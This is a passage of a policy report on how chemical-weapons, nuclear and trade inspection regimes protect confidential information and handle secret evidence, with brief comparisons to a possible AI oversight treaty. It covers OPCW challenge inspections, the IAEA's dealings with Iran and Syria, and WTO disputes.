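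### What happens at the factory gate

In a routine inspection, inspectors mainly check that the plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the treaty, according to UK government guidance for inspected firms (2016). NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, says the plant's managers begin by briefing the team for up to three hours on the site, its main activities, safety, access restrictions and confidentiality rules. The inspectors can then move around the site, ask questions and read records, within their mandate and any facility agreement.

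A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and the state about one site. The two sides normally negotiate it after a first inspection, when both know what is there. It sets out which areas the inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, which instruments they may use, and where the confidential papers stay between visits. For the thiodiglycol plant, it might let inspectors see the production hall and the sales ledger but not the research laboratory. Both sides then know what to expect, and the plant manager doesn't have to work out how to protect the company's secrets during an inspection.

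The chemical industry strongly supported these facility agreements, but Greco records two objections. They were expensive to negotiate site by site, and the secretariat would have to store a detailed description of each plant, which would be worth stealing. Sweden proposed doing without the agreements for both reasons. The final treaty was a compromise. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals generally have an agreement, while plants that handle less dangerous ones have one only if their government asks for it. An agreement can also help a host hide something, because the host knows which rooms the inspectors will not enter. The treaty addresses this with a separate type of inspection, in which the inspectors can ask to go beyond the agreed areas.

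Samples have caused more trouble than documents. A sample from a reactor can show whether a plant made a nerve agent, but a thorough analysis will also show much of the recipe for whatever the plant did make. In 2003, six years after the treaty came into force, the OPCW reported that its members still had not agreed, "despite intense negotiation", on how to protect the confidentiality of samples that inspectors send to outside laboratories.

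### How the chemical industry came round

Companies had a say in these rules before there was a treaty. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and improving relations between Washington and Moscow, revived the negotiations in the 1980s. The main Western industry associations then decided to support a treaty in principle, Greco reports, but insisted on protection for business secrets. Their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, many associations also offered to monitor and regulate themselves in preparation. In June 1991, the major associations jointly submitted their own proposals for verifying that plants were not making weapons.

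It helped that health and environmental officials already inspected chemical plants in many industrial countries. Germany proposed picking extra inspection sites at random, which Greco judged would serve the industry's interest in neutral inspections better than a British quota system. A company picked at random would not look like a suspect. The European industry federation wanted these extra inspections to cover only the most dangerous chemicals, but it lost that argument. Most Western governments thought the limit was far too narrow.

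Governments staged trial inspections in their own countries and reported to the negotiators on what had worked. Several reports found that cooperation between the inspectors and the people who ran the site was essential for solving confidentiality problems quickly. This finding is useful for factories with nothing to hide, but trials with willing hosts give little idea of how an unwilling host would behave.

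By 1991 some of the stiffest resistance came from governments worried about their own military secrets. Several developing countries objected to mandatory inspections at short notice, and the United States had begun to want a limited right to refuse them. Britain responded by testing a compromise at four of its military sites. Inspectors could choose some of the buildings at random and enter only those. Britain concluded that this would work even where it stored nuclear weapons. Papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, show that Spain was still reporting on its own trial in June 1992.

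Choosing buildings at random protects most of a site's secrets, but how well it detects cheating depends on what share of the buildings inspectors may enter and how many contain weapons work. Suppose a base has 40 buildings and the inspectors may enter 10. If one building contains a weapons laboratory, they have a one in four chance of finding it. If the work occupies three buildings, they have a 59 per cent chance of entering at least one. A host that badly wanted the weapons might accept that risk, but it would face it again at every inspection.

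### Inspection on demand

These compromises went into the rules for challenge inspections, which exist to settle a suspicion about a specific place, whether or not anyone has declared it. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory. The secretariat cannot start one itself, and in October 2025 the Director-General reminded members, in a statement from the OPCW (2025), that this is true of all its investigations. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the detailed timetable:

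1. The accuser names the site, with coordinates if possible, and describes the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Under the Convention, three quarters of its members (31) must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If they do nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
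3. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The host may propose a wider boundary around the site. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the area, the host's boundary stands.
5. Meanwhile the host, and then the inspectors, record the vehicles that leave. The inspectors can also take air and soil samples just outside the boundary.
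6. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival at the border. The inspection then lasts up to 84 hours.

The host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. This delay is a tolerable risk for chemical weapons because production equipment is bulky and leaves traces. It would be far too long for an AI inspection, since an engineer can delete a training log in seconds. Inspectors also may not search people who leave or their private cars, so someone could carry out a drive containing a model's weights.

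Once inside, the team works under managed access, in which the host may shield unrelated secrets but must demonstrate compliance. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting one corner of a sheet or letting the team look into a room from the doorway.

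Suppose inspectors suspect that a naval store contains nerve agent, and the navy has covered a row of torpedoes. They may be able to check by looking at the torpedoes' outline, sampling the floor and taking a reading from outside the casing, without seeing the guidance systems. This works because chemical weapons are physical things that differ from most other secrets on a base. The same rules would defeat an inspection of a data centre, where the suspected violation would be a computation. A host that logged off its computers and covered its screens, as the chemical treaty allows, would hide what the inspectors came to see. An AI treaty could keep the host's duty to offer another way of showing compliance, but it would need a different list of things the host may cover.

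The accusing government can send an observer if the host agrees. The observer follows the inspection, may stay in contact with their embassy and sees as much of the site as the host permits. Because the observer answers to a government that already distrusts the host, the Policy on Confidentiality makes that government responsible for protecting whatever the observer learns.

### Why nobody has asked for one

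According to the OPCW's update on readiness, as of July 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force. Nor had anyone used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack. In 2026 France and other members again chose a milder step, a formal request for clarification (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In that procedure the Council passes a question to the state concerned, which has ten days to answer in writing.

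Members have suspected each other of violations. In the treaty's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, about 98 per cent of which researchers attributed to the government. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, so other members could have demanded an inspection from then on.

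The OPCW attributes the procedure's disuse to changes in the threat. Negotiators designed the procedure for different political conditions, and members have since asked for missions tailored to each case, in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Some of these missions needed no compulsion; Britain, for example, invited the inspectors after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

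This explanation fits attacks, where the evidence is at the scene and in the victims' blood. It fits a suspected secret factory less well, and the disclosure dilemma probably plays a part in those cases. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion, and the Director-General passes the request to the accused. A government whose evidence came from an agent inside the factory would struggle to write a convincing request without endangering that agent. Inspectors might also find nothing, perhaps because the host had used its five days to hide the evidence. That would seem to clear the accused, and the Council can afterwards consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. No published evidence shows how much each of these fears has influenced governments.

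Challenge inspections have never been used, but they may still deter violations because a would-be violator cannot be sure that no one will request one. Preparations for them have suffered, however. By May 2025, 51 members had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies the team could use. The secretariat trains for challenge inspections every year, but none of its inspectors has ever carried one out.

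### When the host covers too much

The Policy on Confidentiality forbids a state to use secrecy to hide a violation, and the rules on challenge inspections contain a similar ban. Deciding who applies the ban is harder. Greco found that in 1989 the negotiators had not settled whether the inspectors, the Director-General or the host should have the final say if a disagreement persisted. The rules eventually adopted give different people that say at different stages.

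Inspectors have the final say over the information they have already gathered. If the team still considers a fact relevant to compliance after full consultation, the host cannot object to including it in the preliminary findings. The host also sees a draft of the final report and can ask the secretariat not to circulate confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The secretariat makes the final decision, but should agree where it can.

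In practice, the host decides whether inspectors get through a locked door. They can propose alternatives, and the host must make a reasonable effort to offer some, but inspectors have no right to force the door or pull off a cover. Under the Policy on Confidentiality, they must respect a refusal that is consistent with the host's rights, though the two sides may disagree about whether it is. Inspectors can, however, report the refusal. Every challenge inspection report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and how far this allowed the team to do its job. The report goes to the host's accuser and to the Council.

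The Council then decides how to interpret the refusal. Its members are governments with allies and trade interests, and they may never see the evidence that prompted the request. The Convention requires two thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, so a host escapes a finding against it if just 14 governments vote no or abstain.

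## How do nuclear inspectors handle state secrets and foreign intelligence?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares much less of what it collects with its members than the chemical weapons inspectorate does. Its staff can also follow up a tip without waiting for a government to make a formal accusation. This makes it safer to send the agency a secret, but the accused state has to trust the agency's staff more. Iran says it can no longer trust them, and by late 2026 inspectors were visiting only one of Iran's nuclear plants.

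### What a state hands over

Countries that join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, and each signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that follows a standard pattern. Iran's, *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), requires the government to report how much nuclear material each plant holds, receives and ships, and to describe the plant features that inspectors need to know about to check those figures.

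The check is a form of bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 1,050. If inspectors measure only 1,048, the missing 2 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for". That shortfall could be measurement error if the measurements can be off by 3 kilograms, but it is significant if they are accurate to 200 grams, so the agency has to state both the shortfall and the margin of error.

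These accounts show how busy a plant is but little about how it works. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and if Iran considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must study it on Iranian premises and leave it there. A state can take uranium out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It then reports the uranium's total quantity and composition without giving the agency classified information about the military activity.

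Commercial secrets matter most at enrichment plants, where centrifuges concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. A good centrifuge design is valuable to a competitor and even more valuable to a government that wants a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, a limited number of times a year. These visits let inspectors check whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium, without studying the machines closely.

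After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA wanted to know about places that held no nuclear material. A state that accepts the agency's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or Additional Protocol, also declares its nuclear research, its uranium mines, its makers of centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, whereas the host of a chemical challenge inspection can have five days before it must give access. The host may ask for managed access under the Additional Protocol, but this must not stop the agency from resolving the question that prompted the visit.

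Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol both let a state reject individual inspectors. Under Iran's agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency needs the government's consent to each inspector, and the government can object at any time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. Under the Additional Protocol, a state is taken to have consented if it does not object within three months. States can use this right to keep out spies, but also to apply pressure. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, and presented this as a response to Western pressure on the Board.

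### What the Board sees

Iran's safeguards agreement forbids the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. But the agency may give "specific information" to its Board, on which 35 governments sit, as far as the agency's work requires. It can publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol also requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for secrets, with rules on handling, staff contracts and suspected breaches. The Board approved that regime in 1997 and must review it periodically.

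The Board gets little more than a yearly conclusion about a country in good standing, but it gets a detailed quarterly report about a country under suspicion because it may have to act on the contents. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board can report Iran to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nothing has been diverted to weapons. It does not have to find that a diversion took place. A case can therefore rest on what the state failed to explain, and the intelligence that prompted the questions can stay secret.

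### From a tip to a question

The IAEA uses the term "third-party information" for anything that a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state, from a refused export order to a spy's photographs. According to the agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), such information makes up a very small part of what it holds, whereas states send it about 700,000 accounting entries a year. But those entries cover only what a state has declared. According to Acton, intelligence services are better at finding the first sign of a hidden site, while inspectors are better at confirming it because other governments accept their right to go and look.

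A government that shares intelligence with the agency decides what to show it. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) explains that a government may give the agency photographs of a suspect site but will degrade them first, to hide how good its cameras are or where they were. This also makes the photographs harder to authenticate.

At the IAEA, the material goes to the Department of Safeguards, which has a separate computer network. Papers stay in safes inside secure offices, and staff see only what their duties require. A group of specialists for each country compares tips with the state's own reports, inspectors' measurements, trade data, scientific papers and commercial satellite pictures. A departmental committee reviews the group's conclusions. The IAEA acknowledges that some tips have turned out not to be credible. In 2003 it examined letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger,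 and found that one appeared to be signed by a minister who had left office years before. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

If a tip survives these checks, the agency always approaches the accused state first. The Additional Protocol requires a written reason for each visit, and the agency must let the state explain an inconsistency before drawing a conclusion about it. Both rules could expose an informant, so the staff need a reason that doesn't depend on the tip. If an engineer reveals that a workshop is secretly making centrifuge parts, for example, the staff might look for something they could have noticed anyway, such as a new power line in a satellite picture or a refused order for special steel, and ask about that. If the answer is unconvincing, they can ask to visit and wipe surfaces for dust, which may contain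 traces of uranium. They can show the laboratory results to anyone without mentioning the engineer. Some secret activities leave no such evidence, however, and the agency must then either wait or ask a question that only an insider could have prompted.

### A bombed building in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Israel and the United States believed it was a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium. Neither told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until April 2008, when American officials briefed it and released photographs, some of them from inside the building. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and built a new building on the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, deplored both the delay and the bombing.

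Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. The agency also had satellite pictures, records of Syrian purchases, and evidence that the pumps at the river could have cooled a reactor. Syria replied that the building had been an ordinary military one and refused further visits there and at three other sites. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol. The agency could still have used its power under the standard agreement to demand a special inspection, which goes beyond routine access and is rarely used, but it never did.

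In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025, after the government that had refused the visits fell, the agency reported finding uranium particles at one of the other three sites.

The tip seems to have been accurate, and because the agency had its own evidence, it did not have to ask its members to trust American photographs. But it reached its conclusion nearly four years after the bombing, and inspectors who visited beforehand could have seen the site for themselves. The states that supplied the intelligence withheld it when it would have been most useful to the agency. However, if the agency had asked Syria about the site in the summer of 2007, Syria would have learned that somebody had pictures of the interior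 and would have had time to prepare.

### The file on Iran's weapons work

In 2005 the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents that appeared to describe Iranian studies of explosives, uranium processing and a missile warhead. Other governments provided more material. Iran called the documents forgeries and asked to see them. In a work plan agreed in August 2007, the IAEA promised Iran access to the documentation. It could not fully keep that promise because it had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it had not authorised the agency to hand over copies. Officials showed Iran some of the material and described the rest, while the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly urged those governments to let the agency share more.

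Iran answered in May 2008 with a 117-page document. The agency objected that this response dealt mainly with the form of the papers and gave only brief denials of their substance. Iran argued that nobody could refute documents without being able to examine them.

Iran had good reason to want copies of the documents. The agency had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries by checking names and dates, and a government that has only glimpsed a document on a screen can't do that thoroughly. The suppliers also had good reason to withhold complete copies. A complete copy might have identified the person who took it, and if the accusation was true, Iran would have learned exactly how much it needed to admit. Iran's agreement and the Additional Protocol both guarantee the accused a chance to explain, but neither includes a right to see the evidence. The agreement provides for arbitration of most disputes,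 but not disputes over the Board's findings under Article 19.

In November 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, set out the case against Iran in detail. He said more than ten states had contributed information, the documents ran to over a thousand pages, and the information was credible overall. The agency concluded that Iran had run a structured weapons programme until the end of 2003. Hibbs calls the decision to go public a calculated risk. Russian diplomats had already begun to describe the agency's methods as "intelligence-driven", and they feared that bad information might be used to justify American interference in countries friendly to Moscow. In December 2015 the agency concluded in its final assessment that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. It found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009, and the Board then closed the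 file.

The same questions arose again after Israeli agents took an archive of documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 and Israel shared the contents with the agency. This time inspectors could test some of the intelligence. In February 2019 they took samples at Turquzabad, a site in Tehran that Israel had named, and the laboratory found particles of processed uranium. Iran could respond to this finding without seeing any Israeli document, and it later suggested that a third party might have contaminated the sites. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear work at three places. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, called this "a big lie", according to Press TV's *Nuclear chief Eslami* (2025). Evidence that the agency could show openly did not persuade Iran either, but it made it harder for Iran to argue that the case rested on documents it could not see.

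### Leaked reports

The agency's confidential reports on Iran regularly leak to the press. It sent its latest one to member states on 13 November 2026. Reuters had a story based on it, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), online by 10.24 that morning. The Associated Press had also seen the report.

In late 2020, Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, complained that the IAEA's confidential reports contained too much detail and that the system for distributing them was flawed (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). A simple calculation supports the second complaint. The agency has about 180 members. If each delegation independently had only a 1 per cent chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84 per cent. If only the 35 Board members had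 copies, it would be about 30 per cent. Iran's foreign ministry goes further and calls the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in how the agency is run (Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026)). The calculation is consistent with a structural flaw, but no published evidence supports the claim that it is intentional.

Suppliers of intelligence also leak it. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph of calculations about a nuclear weapon's yield that it had received from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs concluded from conversations in Vienna that the agency had probably already been assessing the graph. Amano would neither confirm nor deny this. The leak allowed Iran's ambassador to argue that Western countries were using the agency to get into other states' national security affairs. Tighter security at the agency could not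 have prevented the leak, because the supplier was free to release its own document.

### Dead scientists and accusations of spying

Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency had linked to the old weapons programme, died in another attack in November 2020. Iran blames Israel for these deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more than ten scientists in air strikes.

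Iranian officials accuse the agency of having helped. In July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed that Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, had given scientists' names to Israel, and that inspectors had spied on nuclear sites (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). According to Iran International, a senior member of parliament alleged that Iran had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes. In September 2026 Iran said that earlier breaches of confidentiality had made sabotage easier (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). Two months later Eslami again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)).

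The public evidence for all this is thin. In June 2025 Iran released documents to discredit Grossi and Israel's ambassador to the agency. The Jerusalem Post thought Iran might have obtained them by hacking. Israel is a member of the agency, so correspondence between the two would not by itself be a breach. Outsiders have been unable to confirm that anyone at the agency handed over a scientist's name. Nobody needed to hand over Fakhrizadeh's, because the Security Council had put him on a public sanctions list in March 2007. His entry mentioned that the agency had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. That entry is troubling in a different way, because a request from inspectors had become part of a public case against a named man, who was later murdered.

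Iran's intelligence minister has also claimed that captured Israeli files show Israel spying on the agency and include photographs of Grossi and his family (Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). If Israel did spy on the agency, it could have obtained Iranian secrets without help from any official, and the remedy would be better computer security rather than replacing the Director General.

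In a confidential report of May 2025, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence", which it has not made public, that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years before. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called Iran's actions incompatible with the spirit of cooperation (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)).

The agency's secrecy rules limit what it can say about particular leaks. It has described its general precautions: encrypted devices, a log of everything staff do on its systems, outside audits, and a duty of silence that continues after people leave. Grossi has responded more directly to the charge that he gave Israel a pretext for war. He said in June 2025 that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and he has often said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. However, Space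 War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* notes that the agency has never condemned the strikes on Iran.

### The break

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined the attack on the 22nd. The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to Iran International. The inspectors had left Iran by 4 July.

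Some inspectors returned later that summer, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran abandoned the agreement in November 2025, after the UN restored sanctions and the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, though it repeated its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. On 7 December Eslami said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

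### What inspectors can still establish

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began. This is close to weapons grade and, with further enrichment, enough for about ten weapons. Inspectors had verified the stock a few days earlier, and the agency normally aims to check such material every month. By September 2026, the agency could no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

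Satellites can still show vehicles, digging and blocked tunnel entrances, but not what is in a container underground. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats think the enrichment plant that Iran did not declare until 2025 is there too, but the agency told its members in November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. In the three months before that, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

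The agency could recover some of the knowledge it has lost. If Iran let inspectors back, they could weigh the remaining uranium and compare it with the June 2025 figure, although bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. Centrifuges would be harder to account for, because Iran stopped the monitoring of their production in 2021 and inspectors have no recent count to compare with. AI training is more like the centrifuge case. A data centre that went unmonitored for 18 months would contain the same chips afterwards, and inspectors could not tell from the chips how many operations they had performed.

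### Could better confidentiality have prevented the break?

It probably could not have prevented Iran's 2025 break with the IAEA. During the June bombing, Eslami sent Grossi four letters, which the agency published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In them he accuses Grossi of inaction and complicity but does not mention leaks. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) attributes the law that followed to security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. It is hard to imagine any government inviting inspectors back to sites that two other states had just bombed and were threatening to bomb again.

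Still, confidentiality was part of the politics. As they passed the law, members of parliament accused the agency of giving intelligence to Israel and the United States. Parliament had passed a similar law in 2020, days after Fakhrizadeh's murder, to end the wider access that Iran had been giving under the Additional Protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions. Fewer leaks over the previous twenty years would have weakened the hardliners' argument and helped Iranian officials who favoured cooperation make their case. The agency could easily have tried to reduce leaks by writing shorter reports for fewer readers.

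Iran's current objection would apply even if the agency never leaked information again. In November 2026, Iran told other members that the United States, which sits on the Board, "will inevitably be informed of" whatever inspectors find, and that nothing guarantees it would not use the information for further attacks. The Board is entitled to the agency's reports, so sharing them with it does not breach confidentiality. The agency could tell the Board less, for example by confirming the quantity of uranium but not its location. That would give governments less information for acting against Iran, but it would also make the agency's findings harder to check for governments that doubted them. The founders of an AI oversight body would face the same choice, because a hostile member of its governing board could use the register of chips as a list of targets.

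## How can a dispute be decided when the evidence is secret?

Member governments vote on what chemical and nuclear inspectors report, and a government can vote without explaining how it weighed the evidence. Judges and trade panels have to publish their reasons, even when one side has withheld the best evidence or shown it only in confidence. Some pairs of governments have avoided judges and raised their complaints in a private meeting. All of these methods have been used in real disputes, and they differ most in how good a chance they give the accused to answer.

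### Trade panels and the locked reading room

A government that thinks another has broken the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can ask for a panel, usually of three independent experts, to hear both sides and publish a ruling. In a dispute over subsidies, the most important evidence may be the price a company charged or the interest it paid on a loan. The WTO's basic rules require every member to keep secret whatever another member marks as confidential, but let each government decide how. Companies wanted stronger protection, so panels began to write extra procedures for business confidential information.

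The WTO panel in a dispute between Brazil and Canada over aircraft attached an early set of confidentiality rules to its report. Anyone who wanted to read the confidential papers had to sign a declaration of secrecy, and nobody who worked for an aircraft manufacturer could read them. The side submitting a document gave one copy to the WTO's secretariat and another to its opponent's diplomatic mission in Geneva, which had to keep it in a safe in a locked room. Readers could take summary notes but not make copies. The document's owner normally had to supply a public summary, and the panel could refuse to consider a document if the owner had marked it confidential without good reason. When the case ended, everyone had to return the papers and destroy the transcripts.

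The panels in the long dispute over Airbus and Boeing went further in protecting confidential information. The United States complained about European governments' loans to Airbus, and the European Union about American support for Boeing. An annex to the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* contains the July 2012 rules for the stage at which a panel checked whether Europe had complied with an earlier ruling. The rules added a higher grade, highly sensitive business information, for material whose release could do exceptional harm, including actual selling prices, production costs, market forecasts and records of sales campaigns. Governments could not use this grade for their own loan contracts, except for passages that revealed such company data.

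Each side could name at most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers to read the highly sensitive material. Other WTO members that had joined the case as third parties could not read it, but each could send up to five people to read the ordinary confidential material. Europeans read American data at the US mission in Brussels, and Americans read European data at the EU's delegation in Washington, so the data's owner controlled the reading room but the readers did not have to cross the Atlantic. The rooms were open from nine to five on working days. Readers left recording devices outside, signed a log, and worked on computers that had no network connection and whose hard drives had to be destroyed after the case. They could take out handwritten notes or aggregated figures.

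The outside advisers could include lawyers hired by Boeing or Airbus, so a lawyer paid by Boeing could read what Airbus charged its customers, provided they did not share it with Boeing. Because the WTO cannot fine or imprison anybody, the main safeguard was that each adviser had to be subject to an enforceable professional code or work under someone who was. This works reasonably well for lawyers, who can lose the right to practise. Experts in AI training have no professional licence that can be revoked, and many expect to work later for a competitor of the company whose secrets they would see.

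The public gets a redacted report. In the Boeing report printed in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019*, three asterisks replace each piece of ordinary confidential information, and a bracketed label replaces anything highly sensitive. The panel may still publish conclusions drawn from the missing figures, so a reader can learn that one manufacturer undercut the other but not by how much. The Airbus panel also arranged for the public to watch some of the argument. It had the opening statements of 16 April 2013 filmed, allowed either side to have confidential passages cut, and scheduled public showings for 18 and 19 April.

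### What Canada would not show

Brazil's Embraer and Canada's Bombardier were rival makers of small passenger jets. Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising its exports, partly through the Export Development Corporation, a state lender that helped foreign airlines buy Canadian aircraft. Under WTO law, a loan is a subsidy only if the borrower gets better terms than the market would offer. Brazil pointed to a loan that financed aircraft for an American airline, ASA, but did not know the interest rate. The panel asked Canada for the loan's terms, and Canada refused to provide them.

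Canada gave two reasons: that Brazil had not yet made out a case that needed an answer, and that the confidentiality procedures were too weak. But Canada had proposed those procedures itself, and the panel had made only one change. At Brazil's request, it let each side keep the other's papers at its own mission instead of reading them only at the secretariat during office hours. Canada feared that people would make photocopies. The panel replied that under Canada's version, a dishonest reader could have copied the same facts by hand.

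Canada also withheld papers about Technology Partnerships Canada, a government programme that had put 87 million dollars into a new Bombardier jet. Canada asked the companies involved to release it from its promises of secrecy, but only Bombardier agreed, with the most sensitive passages blacked out. Canada would not hand over the memorandum on which its ministers had based their decision, because it treated cabinet papers as secret.

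Even without the withheld papers, the panel ruled that the programme's payments were illegal export subsidies. It relied on sixteen other facts, including the programme's stated aims and the export sales that applicants had forecast. Brazil had much less evidence about the state lender's loans. It had a statement by the lender's former president that its financing gave Canadian exporters "an edge", and some figures on the lender's profits. The panel found this insufficient and rejected the claim.

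### When silence counts as evidence

Brazil appealed. It wanted an adverse inference, meaning that the panel should have concluded from Canada's refusal that the loan terms would have hurt Canada's case. In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panels, gave a ruling that is still the fullest treatment of the question in trade law. It went through the problem in three steps:

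1. A panel may ask a party for any information it thinks necessary, at any stage, whether or not the other side has already made out its case.
2. The party has a legal duty to provide it. The treaty uses the word "should", but if governments could refuse at will, they could stop a panel from finding the facts.
3. If the party still refuses, the panel may take the refusal into account along with everything else it knows, and may infer that the missing information was damaging.

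The Appellate Body stressed that such an inference must be a reasonable conclusion from all the facts, not a punishment, so a refusal carries more weight in some cases than in others. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 10 per cent chance that a loan was subsidised, and that governments refuse to disclose the terms of 80 per cent of subsidised loans and 20 per cent of ordinary ones. A refusal is then four times as likely if the loan was subsidised, which raises the odds from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent, still too low for a finding against anyone. If the other evidence had already made the chance 50 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to 80 per cent.

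This is roughly why the panel wanted more from Brazil before it would draw the inference. Canada's refusal supported the inference more strongly than most refusals would, because the panel had given Canada nearly all the protection it had asked for. The Appellate Body remarked that it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it could overturn the panel only for an error of law. It found none, so Brazil lost on this point.

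The governments that joined the appeal disagreed about whether panels should have this power. The European Communities (now the EU) argued that a panel could penalize a refusal to provide information only where a treaty expressly allowed it. The United States accepted that governments might use disputes to search speculatively through each other's files, but wanted a refusal to have some consequence. It pointed out that the accuser normally has to prove its case, so a panel that ignores refusals gives an advantage to whichever government publishes least. That argument seems right, and it would matter even more for AI, because some states publish a great deal about their laboratories and others almost nothing.

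Carnegie and Carson present the case as an example of the disclosure dilemma and describe the withheld material as information that could have helped to clear Canada. The Appellate Body suspected that the material would have hurt Canada. Brazil brought a second case, and in 2002 a new panel found that several of the lender's other aircraft loans were prohibited subsidies. That finding makes the Appellate Body's suspicion more plausible, though it doesn't reveal the terms of the ASA loan.

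### May judges review a claim of national security?

Canada was protecting businesses and ministers, but a state protecting its armed forces can invoke a much stronger rule. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, nothing in the treaty requires a member to supply information if it considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". A separate clause lets members take actions they consider necessary for their security, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations".

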